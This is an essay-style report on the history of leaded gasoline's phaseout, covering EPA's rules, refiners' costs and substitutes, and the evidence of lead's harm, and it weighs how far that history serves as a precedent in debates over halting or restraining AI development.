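# Leaded gasoline's phaseout as a precedent for restraining AI

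## The phaseout and the arguments about AI that cite it

Leaded gasoline is motor fuel containing a small amount of tetraethyl lead, a compound that refiners began adding in the 1920s to make engines run smoothly. Its exhaust released lead into the air wherever there was traffic. Lead is a poison that does its worst damage to children's brains. Until the 1970s, almost all gasoline sold in the world contained lead. Governments then withdrew leaded gasoline country by country, and in July 2021 Algeria became the last to stop selling it for cars.

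The end of leaded gasoline looks like a strong example of restraint, meaning a deliberate decision to slow, limit or give up a technology that someone could otherwise develop or sell. The fuel was profitable and nearly universal, and large companies defended it, yet it is gone. But its phaseout may not show that the world could restrain AI, because drivers kept their cars and bought a different fuel.

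### From Midgley's discovery to Algeria

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air in a cylinder and lights it with a spark. More compression gets more work from each gallon, but too much makes some of the mixture ignite by itself, out of step with the spark. Engineers call this knock. It rattles, wastes power and damages the engine. Octane measures how well a fuel resists knock, and tetraethyl lead was a very cheap way to raise it, since a few grams treated a gallon.

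Gasoline in the early 1920s varied a lot in quality and knocked badly. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that adding lead stopped the knocking. Andrew Miller retells the story in *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I.* (2024), an essay in his newsletter Changing Lanes, and adds that Midgley had already shown that ethanol would work too. General Motors could patent the lead additive but not ethanol.

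Leaded gasoline reached the market in 1923. Within two years, a poisoning disaster at a New Jersey plant had killed five workers, and production had stopped for nine months before resuming. In *The History of the Elimination of Leaded Gasoline*, a short chronology from the Law Library of Congress, Umeda judges that the accident was not enough to change the attitude of government or industry.

Lasting restriction in the United States began with the Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate or ban a fuel additive if its emissions endangered health or interfered with a car's pollution controls. The second ground was important because lead ruins catalytic converters, the exhaust devices that carmakers were about to adopt. In November 1973 EPA (1973) announced limits on the average lead content of each refinery's gasoline, falling from 1.7 grams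 per gallon in July 1975 to 0.6 grams in July 1978. In March 1985 EPA (1985) cut the allowance from 1.10 grams per leaded gallon to 0.50 in July and 0.10 from the start of 1986. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier limits, which averaged leaded and unleaded gallons together. Wilson (1985), in *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action*, called the 1985 cut the agency's greatest single step toward ending the hazard. EPA's experts expected it to spare 172,000 children from ill effects in 1986 alone.

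All of that was a phasedown, a gradual reduction in the amount of lead allowed in gasoline. The American phaseout came later, when Congress set an end date in law in 1990. The rule in the Federal Register (1996) bars, from January 1, 1996, any motor fuel that is made with a lead additive or contains more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon. EPA (1996) described this as the end of a 25-year effort.

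Other countries phased out leaded gasoline at different times. Japan, which Umeda counts as the first country to ban the fuel, took lead out of regular gasoline in 1975 and out of all road fuel by 1986. Germany finished its phaseout in 1996. When the UN Environment Programme started its campaign in 2002, the United States, China and India had already stopped using the fuel, and it remained mostly in poorer countries. North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped by 2016. DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021) reports the UN's announcement that Algeria had ended sales, along with an estimate that the worldwide end of the fuel prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Leaded gasoline was sold for 98 years, including 51 after the Clean Air Act.

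### The case for the precedent

The most explicit appeal to leaded gasoline as a model for AI policy is a three-sentence footnote in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. In that paper, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single international institution with the sole right to train AI models above a set amount of computing power, and a worldwide moratorium on such training by anyone else. The precedent they cite in the main text is CFCs, the refrigerants that destroy the ozone layer. In the footnote, they write that policy deliberately restricted leaded gasoline, the incumbent fuel, and eventually phased it out, which made room for a safer alternative, unleaded gasoline, that was "initially less competitive" but overtook leaded fuel in performance through targeted improvement and a public preference for the less harmful product. They add that the same happened with food colorings,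 and cite no source for either history.

The short note on lead bears on the weakest part of the proposal. The new institution would work on AI designs that people can understand and bound better than today's. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that these designs cannot compete with current black-box designs once those get more computing power, and that competition favors unsafe systems. So they need a reason to think a weaker design can catch up after the law restricts its rival, and unleaded gasoline is their example of a product that did. They present their precedents together as evidence that countries can join to restrict dangerous technologies, but the note on lead is mostly about what happens to the substitute after governments act. They say outright that they do not address political feasibility, so they leave open whether governments would act on AI.

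Unleaded gasoline was not a new technology, since all gasoline was unleaded before 1923. Refiners had to find an affordable way to replace the octane that lead had provided.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts makes a broader argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She disputes the idea that technology follows a fixed path that nobody can slow without extreme measures. She does this mainly by listing technologies that she guesses are economically valuable, but that people have developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. These include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, gene drives, human cloning, geoengineering and much of medicine. For instance, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed half a million people a year worldwide. She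 also points to valuable things that came late even though nobody was trying to stop them. Fleming noticed mold's effect on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people think.

Grace does not mention lead, and it would fit a little awkwardly on her list. Most of her entries are lines of research or products that people held back before they became universal, whereas leaded gasoline was already in nearly every tank. That makes it better evidence in one respect, because the phaseout had to overcome incumbents. It is also an easier case, because people already knew what life without the product would be like.

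Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want an international halt to work on superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks). They, too, leave out lead when they argue that a halt is possible. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they cite nuclear power, drug approval, housing and the licensing of hair stylists. They think much of this regulation does more harm than good, which strengthens their argument, because people who can restrict even housing and medicine can hardly claim to be unable to restrict AI.

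### The case against

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives largely fix which technologies humanity develops and in what order. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, so they have a stake in whether this is true. As evidence they cite simultaneous inventions, such as the method of smelting aluminum that Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found independently in 1886. The part of their argument that bears on leaded gasoline is narrower and much more plausible. They expect the objection that the United States nearly gave up nuclear power, and they answer that restraint is easy where there are "readily available substitutes that work about as well for nearly as cheap." A country without reactors can get its electricity from coal, gas or hydropower.

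They think the real test of restraint is a technology that gives its owner something irreplaceable. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which states built and stockpiled despite efforts to limit their spread. They also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers defeated, and the American controls on encryption that collapsed within five years in the 1990s. They admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but say that cloning would take decades to bring benefits and that only one generation has had the chance to refuse it. AI, they argue, could raise productivity in nearly every line of work, so a nation that declined it would quickly fall behind. In their view, governments might delay or regulate such a technology but could not forgo it.

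Grace also lists nuclear weapons as something the world slowed. Much of the disagreement depends on whether a writer is asking for the spread of a technology to be slowed or for the technology to be given up, which is a larger achievement. Grace complains that people who think about AI risk often treat any delay short of forever as no delay at all.

Barnett and colleagues never discuss lead, but their test seems to extend to it naturally. Carmakers and drivers wanted octane, refiners had other ways to supply it, and no country lost a war or an export market by giving up lead. If that is right, leaded gasoline belongs in the same category as nuclear energy, and its disappearance is poor evidence about whether a technology with no close substitute can be restrained.

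The word "easy" is harder to apply to AI. If Miller is right that Midgley had shown ethanol to work before leaded gasoline went on sale, then leaded gasoline lasted 98 years even though a substitute was available the whole time. A substitute may be necessary for restraint, but it was plainly not sufficient. Whether one is cheap enough also depends on the decade and on who is paying.

In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, quotes the Mechanize post at length and answers it section by section. His complaint about the post's method seems partly fair. No history could count against the theory if every technology people have refused is classed as either not decisive or bound to arrive later. The post's handling of cloning somewhat fits this pattern. But the claim about substitutes can be tested on its own, and a counterexample would be a technology that the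 world gave up despite its large, quick and irreplaceable advantages.

Drago's more important reply is that people can make substitutes. For a long time nothing could replace fossil fuels at a reasonable price. Governments and investors who saw the damage funded renewable energy until it could compete. He argues that the more harm a technology does, the bigger the market for a version without that harm. He would like AI developers to build substitutes too, in the form of systems that assist workers instead of replacing them, powerful tools for narrow domains, and models that answer to individual users. His own company works on the last of these, so he too has a commercial interest. He admits that he cannot guarantee the plan will work.

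This is the same argument as the one in the 2023 footnote, but with a different fuel. Drago also accepts the Mechanize test in part, agreeing that people need an alternative and disputing only that they must wait for one to appear. The remaining question is whether a safer kind of AI could come close enough to the dangerous kind, soon enough. Barnett and colleagues think that a system that still needs a human will always lose to one that doesn't. Drago thinks AI that assists people is worth more today and could improve faster, because it has more customers.

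In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit argues against the determinism on different grounds. He grants that humanity is not very coordinated now, but says its capacity to act on purpose seems to be growing, and that a civilization with that capacity would be able to choose its technologies. He does not cite lead, but the UN campaign against leaded gasoline, which continued until the last country stopped using it, would be a modest example of such deliberate action, in a case where the stakes for each government were low.

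### Other lessons from the same story

Most writers on AI who mention leaded gasoline don't discuss whether a ban would work. Yudkowsky and Soares include Midgley in a parable in chapter 12 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and explain why in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the book's website. Midgley poisoned himself with the lead he insisted was safe. They compare him to Isaac Newton, who made himself ill with mercury, and Ronald Fisher, a smoker and statistician whose work supplied arguments against the link between cigarettes and cancer. All three men, they write, deluded themselves into thinking that something dangerous was safe. They acknowledge that the parallel with AI is imperfect, since several heads of AI companies say openly that their technology might kill everyone. Their lesson is about inventors' judgment and doesn't depend on how leaded gasoline was phased out.

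Engineers normally build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that this process failed with leaded gasoline because the harm was not obvious and a test would have had to run for decades at large scale to reveal it. He worries that some AI failures will be of this kind.

In his Changing Lanes essay, Miller stresses instead that people did see the danger. Alice Hamilton, the Harvard physician who had documented industrial lead poisoning, warned in 1925 that the additive was a public health hazard, and industry dismissed the warning. Both accounts can be true, since the poisoning of plant workers was visible at once and the slow effects on a whole population were not. But Wentworth's account is a reason to distrust testing, while Miller's is a reason to listen to critics before a product spreads. Miller's examples of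 AI that resembles leaded gasoline are fairly ordinary harms, such as an Amazon hiring tool that learned to rate women lower. When he calls for international agreement on dangerous AI, he cites as precedent not leaded gasoline but mustard gas, which the world outlawed in 1925, eight years after its first use in battle.

Judge Glock, director of research at the Manhattan Institute, comes closest to treating the phaseout as a precedent, and he uses it to argue against restraint. In *Tech Panic, Then and Now* (Sellgren, 2025), an interview with Juliette Sellgren, he calls leaded gasoline one of the most disastrous experiments in modern history and says that government was right to end it. He generally prefers lawsuits to regulation, but lawsuits could not have worked here because if everyone's IQ drops by two points, nobody can say who should sue whom. Lead was a clear externality, a cost that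 users of a product impose on others without paying for it. Regulators also had what he calls a clean lever, since they could tell refiners to stop putting lead in gasoline.

Glock argues that AI has few obvious externalities and no lever for regulators like the limit on grams of lead per gallon. Even supposing, for argument's sake, that AI might turn on its creators, he finds a pause absurd because nobody can say what would happen at the end of it and because China would keep working. But that supposition undermines his point about externalities, since human extinction would be an enormous one. His case then rests on the lack of a lever and on China. Hausenloy and colleagues propose capping the computing power used to train a model. This cap is cruder than the limit on lead, and they acknowledge that better algorithms would force regulators to keep lowering it, but it is the kind of instruction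 that Glock says governments are good at giving.

Explicit citations of leaded gasoline as a precedent for restraining AI are few and brief, such as a footnote in one proposal. The larger debate over whether societies can give up valuable technologies mostly uses nuclear power, weapons and cloning as examples. Leaded gasoline is a relevant test case, but neither side has analyzed it thoroughly.

### Where the readings part

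The two camps disagree most about substitutes. Octane is a single number, so refiners could measure whether a lead-free blend performed as well as leaded gasoline. No comparable measure exists for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A bounded or assistive system might meet the needs of a hospital or a bank but fall far short for a government that wants an edge over its rivals.

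They also disagree about who gains. Umeda came to doubt the simple account of Japan's phaseout, in which reports of high blood lead near a busy Tokyo crossing in April 1970 turned the public against leaded gasoline. She found that in February of that year Japanese carmakers and the trade ministry had already moved toward technology that needed unleaded gasoline, because they expected stricter exhaust standards in the United States. The scare added strong pressure, but a powerful industry had its own reasons to accept the change. Anyone who uses the phaseout as a model for AI has to say which industry would have such reasons. Drago's answer is the companies that would sell people tools to help them keep their jobs. Barnett and colleagues would reply that the largest gains go to whoever automates fully.

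Doctors could eventually measure the harm from lead in living people. The harm Yudkowsky and Soares fear from superintelligence has not happened, and if they are right, it would leave no one alive to measure it. This difference could be an argument for acting on weaker proof than regulators had in 1973, or a reason to expect that governments will not act.

Countries could phase out leaded gasoline at different times because each one that took lead out of its own fuel got cleaner air whatever its neighbors did. Algeria's delay harmed mainly Algerians. Hausenloy and colleagues also imagine starting with the United States and a small group of other nations, but the danger they describe would cross borders, so a single capable country that kept training models could undo the others' restraint.

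## Substitutes, catalytic converters and who stood to gain

Refiners could raise octane in several other ways, but none was quite as cheap as lead. In the 1920s, a penny's worth of tetraethyl lead treated a gallon, according to *ETHYL*, Kovarik's (2005) history of the additive. Whether leaded gasoline was easy to give up therefore depends on how much more the other methods cost, which EPA estimated in detail before its 1985 cut.

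### Octane without lead

Refiners replaced lead mainly by processing gasoline further. Crude oil contains many kinds of hydrocarbon molecule, and some cause knock much more readily than others. A reformer turns low-octane molecules into aromatics, ring-shaped molecules such as benzene and toluene that resist knock. An isomerization unit rearranges straight chains of carbon atoms into branched ones, which also raises octane. Running a reformer harder gives more octane but less gasoline from each barrel, so each extra point of octane costs more than the last.

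Refiners could also blend in other high-octane ingredients, such as butane, ethanol or MTBE, a liquid derived from petroleum. Another option, the manganese additive MMT, works in tiny doses as lead does, but regulators had banned it from unleaded gasoline because it damaged catalytic converters.

Some of the replacements for lead were also harmful. MTBE gets into groundwater, and California had recently outlawed it when The Nation published a long investigation of the lead business in 2000. Benzene can cause cancer. Companies still selling lead additives to poor countries emphasized these dangers, warning that customers might swap one risk for a worse one. The Nation's figures don't support that warning. The magazine attributes 47 cancers to benzene used in place of lead, and cites an estimate that lead-related heart disease killed up to 5,000 Americans a year before the phaseout. Still,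 a government that bans lead without limiting benzene leaves refiners free to choose whichever replacement is cheapest.

### What the industry knew in the 1920s

General Motors had studied ethanol and benzene before it discovered the lead additive. Kovarik (1994), in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, reconstructs the research from laboratory files that became public in 1991. Charles Kettering, who ran the laboratory, and his assistant Midgley studied "high percentage" additives, which might make up a tenth to a half of the fuel, and "low percentage" additives, which worked at a few grams per gallon. They patented a half-and-half mixture of benzene and gasoline. In October 1921, two months before the lead discovery, Midgley drove from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on gasoline containing 30 percent alcohol.

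By 1925 workers had died making tetraethyl lead, and the Public Health Service was considering whether it was safe to sell. Midgley now told chemists that, so far as science knew, it was "the only material available." A few months after the Service held a conference on the question, Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote to Kettering that benzene blends prevented knock as well as leaded gasoline or better. According to Kovarik, Howard added that Standard's own blend was so well established around Baltimore and Washington that the company could not replace it with leaded fuel.

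These documents are good evidence that executives misled the public, but weaker evidence that ethanol could have replaced lead nationwide at a similar price. The most encouraging price on record, 10 to 20 cents a gallon, comes from a Ford employee's letter about a German process that made only 60,000 gallons a month. An ethanol blend needed a lot of alcohol, whereas lead needed no new source of fuel. Lead was also lucrative. In 1923 Midgley calculated that it could earn about $36 million a year from a fifth of the gasoline market.

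Kettering at first saw lead as a temporary step toward alcohol fuel. Lead would let carmakers build high-compression engines, which could switch to alcohol when oil ran out. Geologists then expected that to happen by the 1940s or 1950s. But drillers found more oil, lead made money, and the plan lapsed.

### The price of the substitute in 1985

*Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), the analysis behind EPA's 1985 rule, used a computer model of American refining, with about 350 equations, to find the cheapest way to meet the country's demand for fuel. The economists ran the model with the old lead limit and again with the 1986 limit, and took the difference between the two total costs as the cost of the rule. If the model overstated refiners' flexibility, both totals would be too low, but the errors would largely cancel out.

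The rule was projected to cost $608 million in 1986, falling to $441 million by 1992 as older cars left the road. Refiners had idle equipment, and the rule would raise the use of their reformers from 50 to 67 percent of capacity. The cost of adding one point of octane to a barrel would rise from about 16 cents to 29, but octane was a small part of the price of gasoline.

The cost per gallon is easy to work out. Americans were expected to buy about 100.3 billion gallons in 1986, so $608 million comes to 0.6 cents a gallon. EIA's *Motor Gasoline Retail Prices, U.S. City Average* (2013) gives an average pump price of $1.196 for 1985, which makes the added cost about half of one percent. If buyers of leaded gasoline paid for all of it, the cost was 1.6 cents on each of 37.5 billion gallons, or about 1.5 percent of the $1.115 that leaded regular cost. (The refining costs are in 1983 dollars, but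 adjusting for inflation barely changes these shares.)

The Lead Industries Association hired consultants who put the 1988 cost of reducing lead in gasoline at $995 million, about twice what EPA then estimated. When EPA's economists ran their own model with the consultants' assumptions, they got almost the same figure, so the dispute was about assumptions, such as the return refiners would need on new equipment. Even the industry's figure works out to only one cent a gallon.

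Schwartz and colleagues set the cost for 1986 against these benefits:

| Effect of the rule in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---:|
| Added refining cost | 608 |
| Savings on vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Children's medical care and schooling | 600 |
| Less pollution other than lead | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Fewer illnesses and deaths from high blood pressure in men | 5,897 |

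EPA did not rely on the blood pressure estimate, because the studies behind it were too new. It also didn't need the estimate, because lead corrodes exhaust systems and fouls spark plugs, and the savings on maintenance alone were larger than the refining cost. Motorists as a group would have saved money even if lead had been harmless to health.

That is a much easier trade than most proposals for restraint involve. Drivers hadn't already switched partly because the price they saw was misleading. Unleaded regular cost less than two cents a gallon more to make than leaded, but about seven cents more at the pump, perhaps because stations advertised cheap leaded gasoline to draw customers in. The savings on repairs came later and were harder to notice.

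### Letting refiners adjust at different speeds

A refinery with modern reformers could replace lead much more cheaply than one without. From 1982 EPA let refineries trade the right to use lead. If the limit was 1.10 grams per gallon, one refinery could sell gasoline with 1.20 grams as long as another made the same amount with 1.00 and sold it the unused allowance. The total amount of lead stayed the same, and the refineries that could cut lead most cheaply made more of the cuts. By the second quarter of 1984 about 73 percent of refiners were taking part.

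In 1985 EPA added banking, which let refiners save unused lead rights for later. A refinery that made five million gallons with 0.90 grams of lead per gallon while the limit was 1.10 could bank a million grams. It could then use them to make ten million gallons at 0.20 grams after the limit had fallen to 0.10. Schwartz and colleagues expected banking to save about $200 million by the end of 1987.

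The system depended on honest reporting, because a refiner that understated its lead use could sell rights it appeared not to have used. In 1986 GAO, the audit office of Congress, took up a request to examine how well EPA verified the reported figures and what it did about violators.

Permit trading suited lead because the harm depended mostly on the total amount burned. It would be much less suitable for a cap on AI training. If the danger comes from a single very capable model, a company could buy its rivals' permits for computing power and train the model the cap was meant to prevent.

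### How carmakers came to need unleaded fuel

Even a cheap substitute needs demand, and the car industry was the first powerful industry to want unleaded gasoline. It had not initially supported efforts to clean up the air. In January 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case that September.

The amended Clean Air Act of 1970 then required new cars to emit far less hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides by a fixed date. These limits addressed smog and other air pollution but did not cover lead. General Motors had expected a stricter law, and in January 1970 its president, Ed Cole, announced that the company would meet it with catalytic converters, starting in 1974. EPA also concluded that only catalytic converters could meet the limits.

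A catalytic converter passes exhaust over a catalyst, typically platinum, which helps turn the pollutants into less harmful gases. When lead damaged the type fitted to nearly all cars after 1981, hydrocarbon emissions rose to six times their normal level and carbon monoxide emissions to four times.

Carmakers therefore needed unleaded gasoline on sale wherever their customers might drive, but stations had little reason to stock it before the cars existed. EPA solved this in 1973 by requiring service stations to offer at least one grade with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon (McGarity, 1994, *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation*). Oil companies sued, arguing that they could not clean the lead out of their tanks and fuel lines in time, and mostly lost. The new cars had narrow filler necks that fit only the nozzles on unleaded pumps.

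By this time General Motors had nothing to lose from the end of leaded gasoline. It had set up the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey in 1924 to sell the additive, but the two companies sold Ethyl to a small Virginia paper company in 1962. The Nation could not establish why they sold, but profits had been flat, the patents had expired in 1947, and antitrust lawyers were taking an interest in the du Pont family's holdings in General Motors. Ethyl was furious about Cole's announcement. General Motors might have chosen converters even if it had still owned half of Ethyl, since it made its money from cars, but the sale made the choice simpler.

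Catalytic converters did not end the use of leaded gasoline. Carmakers' interests brought unleaded gasoline to stations, but eliminating leaded gasoline took further regulation. An EPA survey in 1983 found that about 15.5 percent of vehicles requiring unleaded gasoline were running on leaded, because it was cheaper and had higher octane. Drivers got around the narrow filler neck by damaging it or using a funnel. In 1985 EPA forecast that lead use in 1988 would be 67 percent higher than it had predicted three years earlier. Its economists thought that without a new rule, leaded fuel would not fall below a fifth of all gasoline sold.

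The rules also changed companies' interests. By the early 1980s, large refiners had rebuilt their plants to make mostly unleaded gasoline. But EPA had given small refiners looser limits, and new firms called "blenders" sprang up to exploit them, buying cheap low-octane gasoline abroad and mixing in leaded fuel. These firms and the makers of lead additives wanted to keep leaded gasoline on the market. McGarity takes this as a warning against extending deadlines too readily, since each delay can give someone a new reason to ask for another.

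### The fuel that kept its lead

Small piston-engined aircraft, which kept burning leaded gasoline after cars had stopped, offer a test of the substitute argument. The more powerful of their engines need fuel of about 100 octane, and knock that ruins an engine is much more dangerous in the air than on a road.

Some fuels that worked in cars had been unsuitable for aircraft from the beginning. When Midgley tested fuels for the Army during the First World War, he and Kettering rejected pure benzene because it froze at 40 degrees Fahrenheit, and the air at altitude could be more than 100 degrees colder than that. They rejected pure ethanol because it holds less energy, so an airplane might have to carry a third more fuel for the same flight.

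In 2022 the Federal Aviation Administration approved an unleaded 100-octane fuel, G100UL, for piston airplanes, but few airports sold it at first. A 2024 law requires airports that sold leaded fuel to keep it available until the end of 2030, or later in Alaska, unless they offer an approved unleaded fuel that nearly all piston aircraft can use. So leaded aviation gasoline is still on sale in late 2026, more than fifty years after EPA began limiting lead in fuel for cars.

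This supports the sceptics, since officials in the same country knew lead was poisonous but left it in the one common fuel that had no accepted replacement. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the market for aviation gasoline is tiny, which gave refiners little reason to spend money on a replacement, and for decades nobody set them a firm deadline.

A deadline can prompt companies to offer substitutes. McGarity describes the pesticide mirex, which the Agriculture Department sprayed over the South to kill fire ants. The only other registered product was also under threat of a ban. In the 1970s the parties to a legal dispute nevertheless agreed to end the use of mirex within two years, and four companies applied to register substitutes before the deadline. Until then the government had given mirex away, so there had been no market for anything else. McGarity thinks it is unwise to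 gamble on substitutes appearing when the consequences of failure would be severe, and notes that in the early 1970s Congress would not risk banning the internal combustion engine.

### Whether AI has a substitute

AI is more like the engine than the additive, because it does many jobs and a great deal of money depends on its getting better at them. Large technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. Drago mentions that Meta reportedly offered a single AI researcher $1.5 billion. By comparison, EPA estimated that in 1986 its 1985 rule would cost the whole country about $2 billion in today's money.

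AI is also dual use, with both military and civilian applications. In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven, which used image-recognition software to pick out objects in drone footage. Google worked on the project, but after its employees protested, it said in 2018 that it would not renew the contract. Other companies carried on the work. By contrast, the armed forces had switched to unleaded gasoline by 1976 wherever they could get it, after a large Army test found no detectable increase in engine valve problems. They could give up leaded gasoline without losing anything they cared about, but they have no such assurance about giving up better targeting software.

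Yudkowsky and Soares think the sacrifice would be smaller than it sounds. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that governments could halt work on more capable AI and still let people keep today's chatbots and self-driving cars. They would also allow medical AI, if it had proper oversight and did not become too general. Inspectors would need to distinguish data centers running existing models from those building better ones, and the more reliably they could do that, the less people would have to give up. Yudkowsky and Soares also think most people are not asking for the advances that a halt would prevent.

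A halt to the development of more capable AI seems to take nothing away from ordinary users, who could keep using existing systems. In that respect it would require less of the public than the lead phaseout, which made drivers change fuels. But the people who pay for frontier AI are mostly paying for what it might do next. Investors have put in money because they expect much more capable systems, and a government that wants an advantage over a rival gains little from a model the rival also has. An agreement that also bound rivals would largely address Barnett and colleagues' point about falling behind, but it would not make up investors' losses.

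Narrow AI systems could be a partial substitute. Drago wants "AlphaFold for everything," a reference to the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Such tools could plausibly deliver many of the medical benefits people hope AI will bring, but they would be less useful to a company that plans to automate whole jobs. Drago also thinks the chance to build alternatives may not last, because demand for tools that assist workers is strongest while those workers still have wages to spend. Refiners did not face this time limit, because drivers were going to need octane every year.

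The catalytic converter suggests a different route, in which a large industry comes to need the safer product for its own reasons. Carmakers needed unleaded gasoline at stations they did not own, because leaded fuel from any pump would wreck their converters. Hospitals, banks and insurers want reliable AI and have money and political influence, but each needs only its own systems to be reliable. A dangerous model in another company's data center does not affect a hospital's diagnostic software, at least until something goes badly wrong.

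Cybersecurity is a closer parallel. A bank is exposed if anyone releases a model that is very good at breaking into computers, so it has a reason to want limits on other people's AI. But unlike carmakers, who had no use for lead once they had chosen the converter, the bank also has a reason to want the same model for itself, to find the holes in its software before a thief does.

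## How harm was proved and why withdrawal took fifty years

Tetraethyl lead first killed the people who made it. Seven workers died at General Motors and DuPont plants between September 1923 and the fall of 1924, according to Kovarik, and few outsiders noticed. Five more workers then died within a single week at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, and their deaths made front pages around the world. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded gasoline. In 1925 the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of medical experts appointed by the Surgeon General considered whether the fuel endangered the public.

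### A pause that cleared the product

The committee worked for about seven months. It reviewed a study of men who handled leaded gasoline in garages and filling stations in Cincinnati and Dayton. The study found some damage to red blood cells but no outward signs of lead poisoning. To estimate everyone else's exposure, the committee relied on a test by Ethyl's own laboratory, which suggested that 70 percent of the lead stayed inside the engine. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban, and sales resumed that year.

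The committee's members knew they had studied only a few people for a short time. They warned that conditions might be very different if leaded gasoline became widespread, and they asked for the research to continue. But independent research stalled for about forty years, while the lead industry paid for its own research under Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director.

Kehoe argued that lead occurs naturally in the body, that people excrete it, and that it does no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. He based these figures partly on experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed measured doses of lead for months or years. Such experiments could show when an adult became visibly ill, but not whether a child was learning more slowly. Still, anyone who wanted lead out of gasoline now had to prove that it did harm at ordinary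 levels. The companies selling it funded most of the research and could often restrict what scientists published.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth, but lead from the air, clothing and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he wrote that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere contained 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. If so, Kehoe had mistaken a typical level of lead for a natural one. Patterson lost research funding over this work, and members of a university board who worked for oil companies pressed his dean to dismiss him.

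Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist, challenged the threshold. His team collected teeth, which record past exposure better than blood does, from 2,500 primary school children. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers accounted for family background. By 1990, Needleman and a colleague had combined twelve later studies into strong evidence of the same effect, as *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children* recounts. In 1982 a scientist working with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data, and in 1991 a law firm representing Ethyl prompted another investigation, but both cases ended in his favor.

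### Limits before proof

EPA set its first health-based limits while this argument was still going on. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, Bridbord and Hanson (2009) describe drafting the rule in their first full-time jobs. They think EPA's sceptics left them alone because nobody expected them to succeed.

EPA's first proposal, in February 1972, used an equation that related lead in the air to lead in the blood. Critics objected that it ignored other sources of lead, and EPA dropped it. The next version emphasized that small children swallow dirt and dust, which contained a lot of lead near busy roads. Elliot Richardson, the health secretary, still saw "no firm evidence" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. EPA thought Patterson was probably right but chose not to rely on his work. His findings were hard to connect to particular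 amounts of lead in gasoline, and the industry had attacked them vigorously. In October 1973 an environmental group won a court order giving EPA 30 days to decide, and the agency issued the rule that December.

Ethyl sued, and in January 1975 a panel of judges set the limits aside. *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*, a commentary in Environmental Law Reporter, observed that lead indisputably ruined catalytic converters, but that on health there was "little agreement on anything." In March 1976 the full court reversed the panel, holding that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and that EPA did not have to prove actual harm before regulating. The United States therefore began restricting lead because of a well-founded suspicion, before the best evidence was available.

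### The national blood survey

That evidence came from a government health survey that covered 27,801 people between 1976 and 1980. Federal scientists tested the blood of 9,933 of them for lead, according to LEAD Action News, an Australian newsletter. Joseph Annest and colleagues published the results in 1983. Over the course of the survey, average blood lead fell by about 37 percent, to less than 10 micrograms per decilitre, almost in step with the amount of lead going into gasoline, which fell by about half.

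Lead in gasoline and lead in blood could have fallen together for unrelated reasons, so the other evidence is important. The D.C. Circuit's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983) reviews much of it. Blood lead peaked every summer, when people drove more and refiners used more lead, whereas exposure from paint and food stayed roughly constant. Soil in the front yards of city houses contained two to three times as much lead as soil in the back yards.

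Researchers in Turin had an even more direct test, because refiners there for a time used lead from the Broken Hill mine in Australia, whose mix of isotopes (atoms of slightly different weight) differs from that of local lead. The refiners had stopped by 1979, and the Australian signature in people's blood then fell by about 30 percent, which suggests that gasoline had supplied a similar share of the lead in their bodies. The share seems to have been larger in America, where blood lead fell by more than a third when gasoline lead halved. Part of that fall may reflect cuts in lead from food and paint, which Bridbord and Hanson think contributed to the longer decline.

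The survey came just in time to keep EPA from relaxing its limit on lead in gasoline. In February 1982, during the Reagan administration's push for deregulation, the agency asked whether it should do so. All 60 independent health professionals and all 32 state and local governments that commented were opposed. By August the agency had changed course, and in October it issued a stricter rule that it expected to cut lead use in 1990 by 58 percent. Annest's paper had not been published yet, but EPA already had the survey data, and a consultant had used them to predict future blood lead levels.

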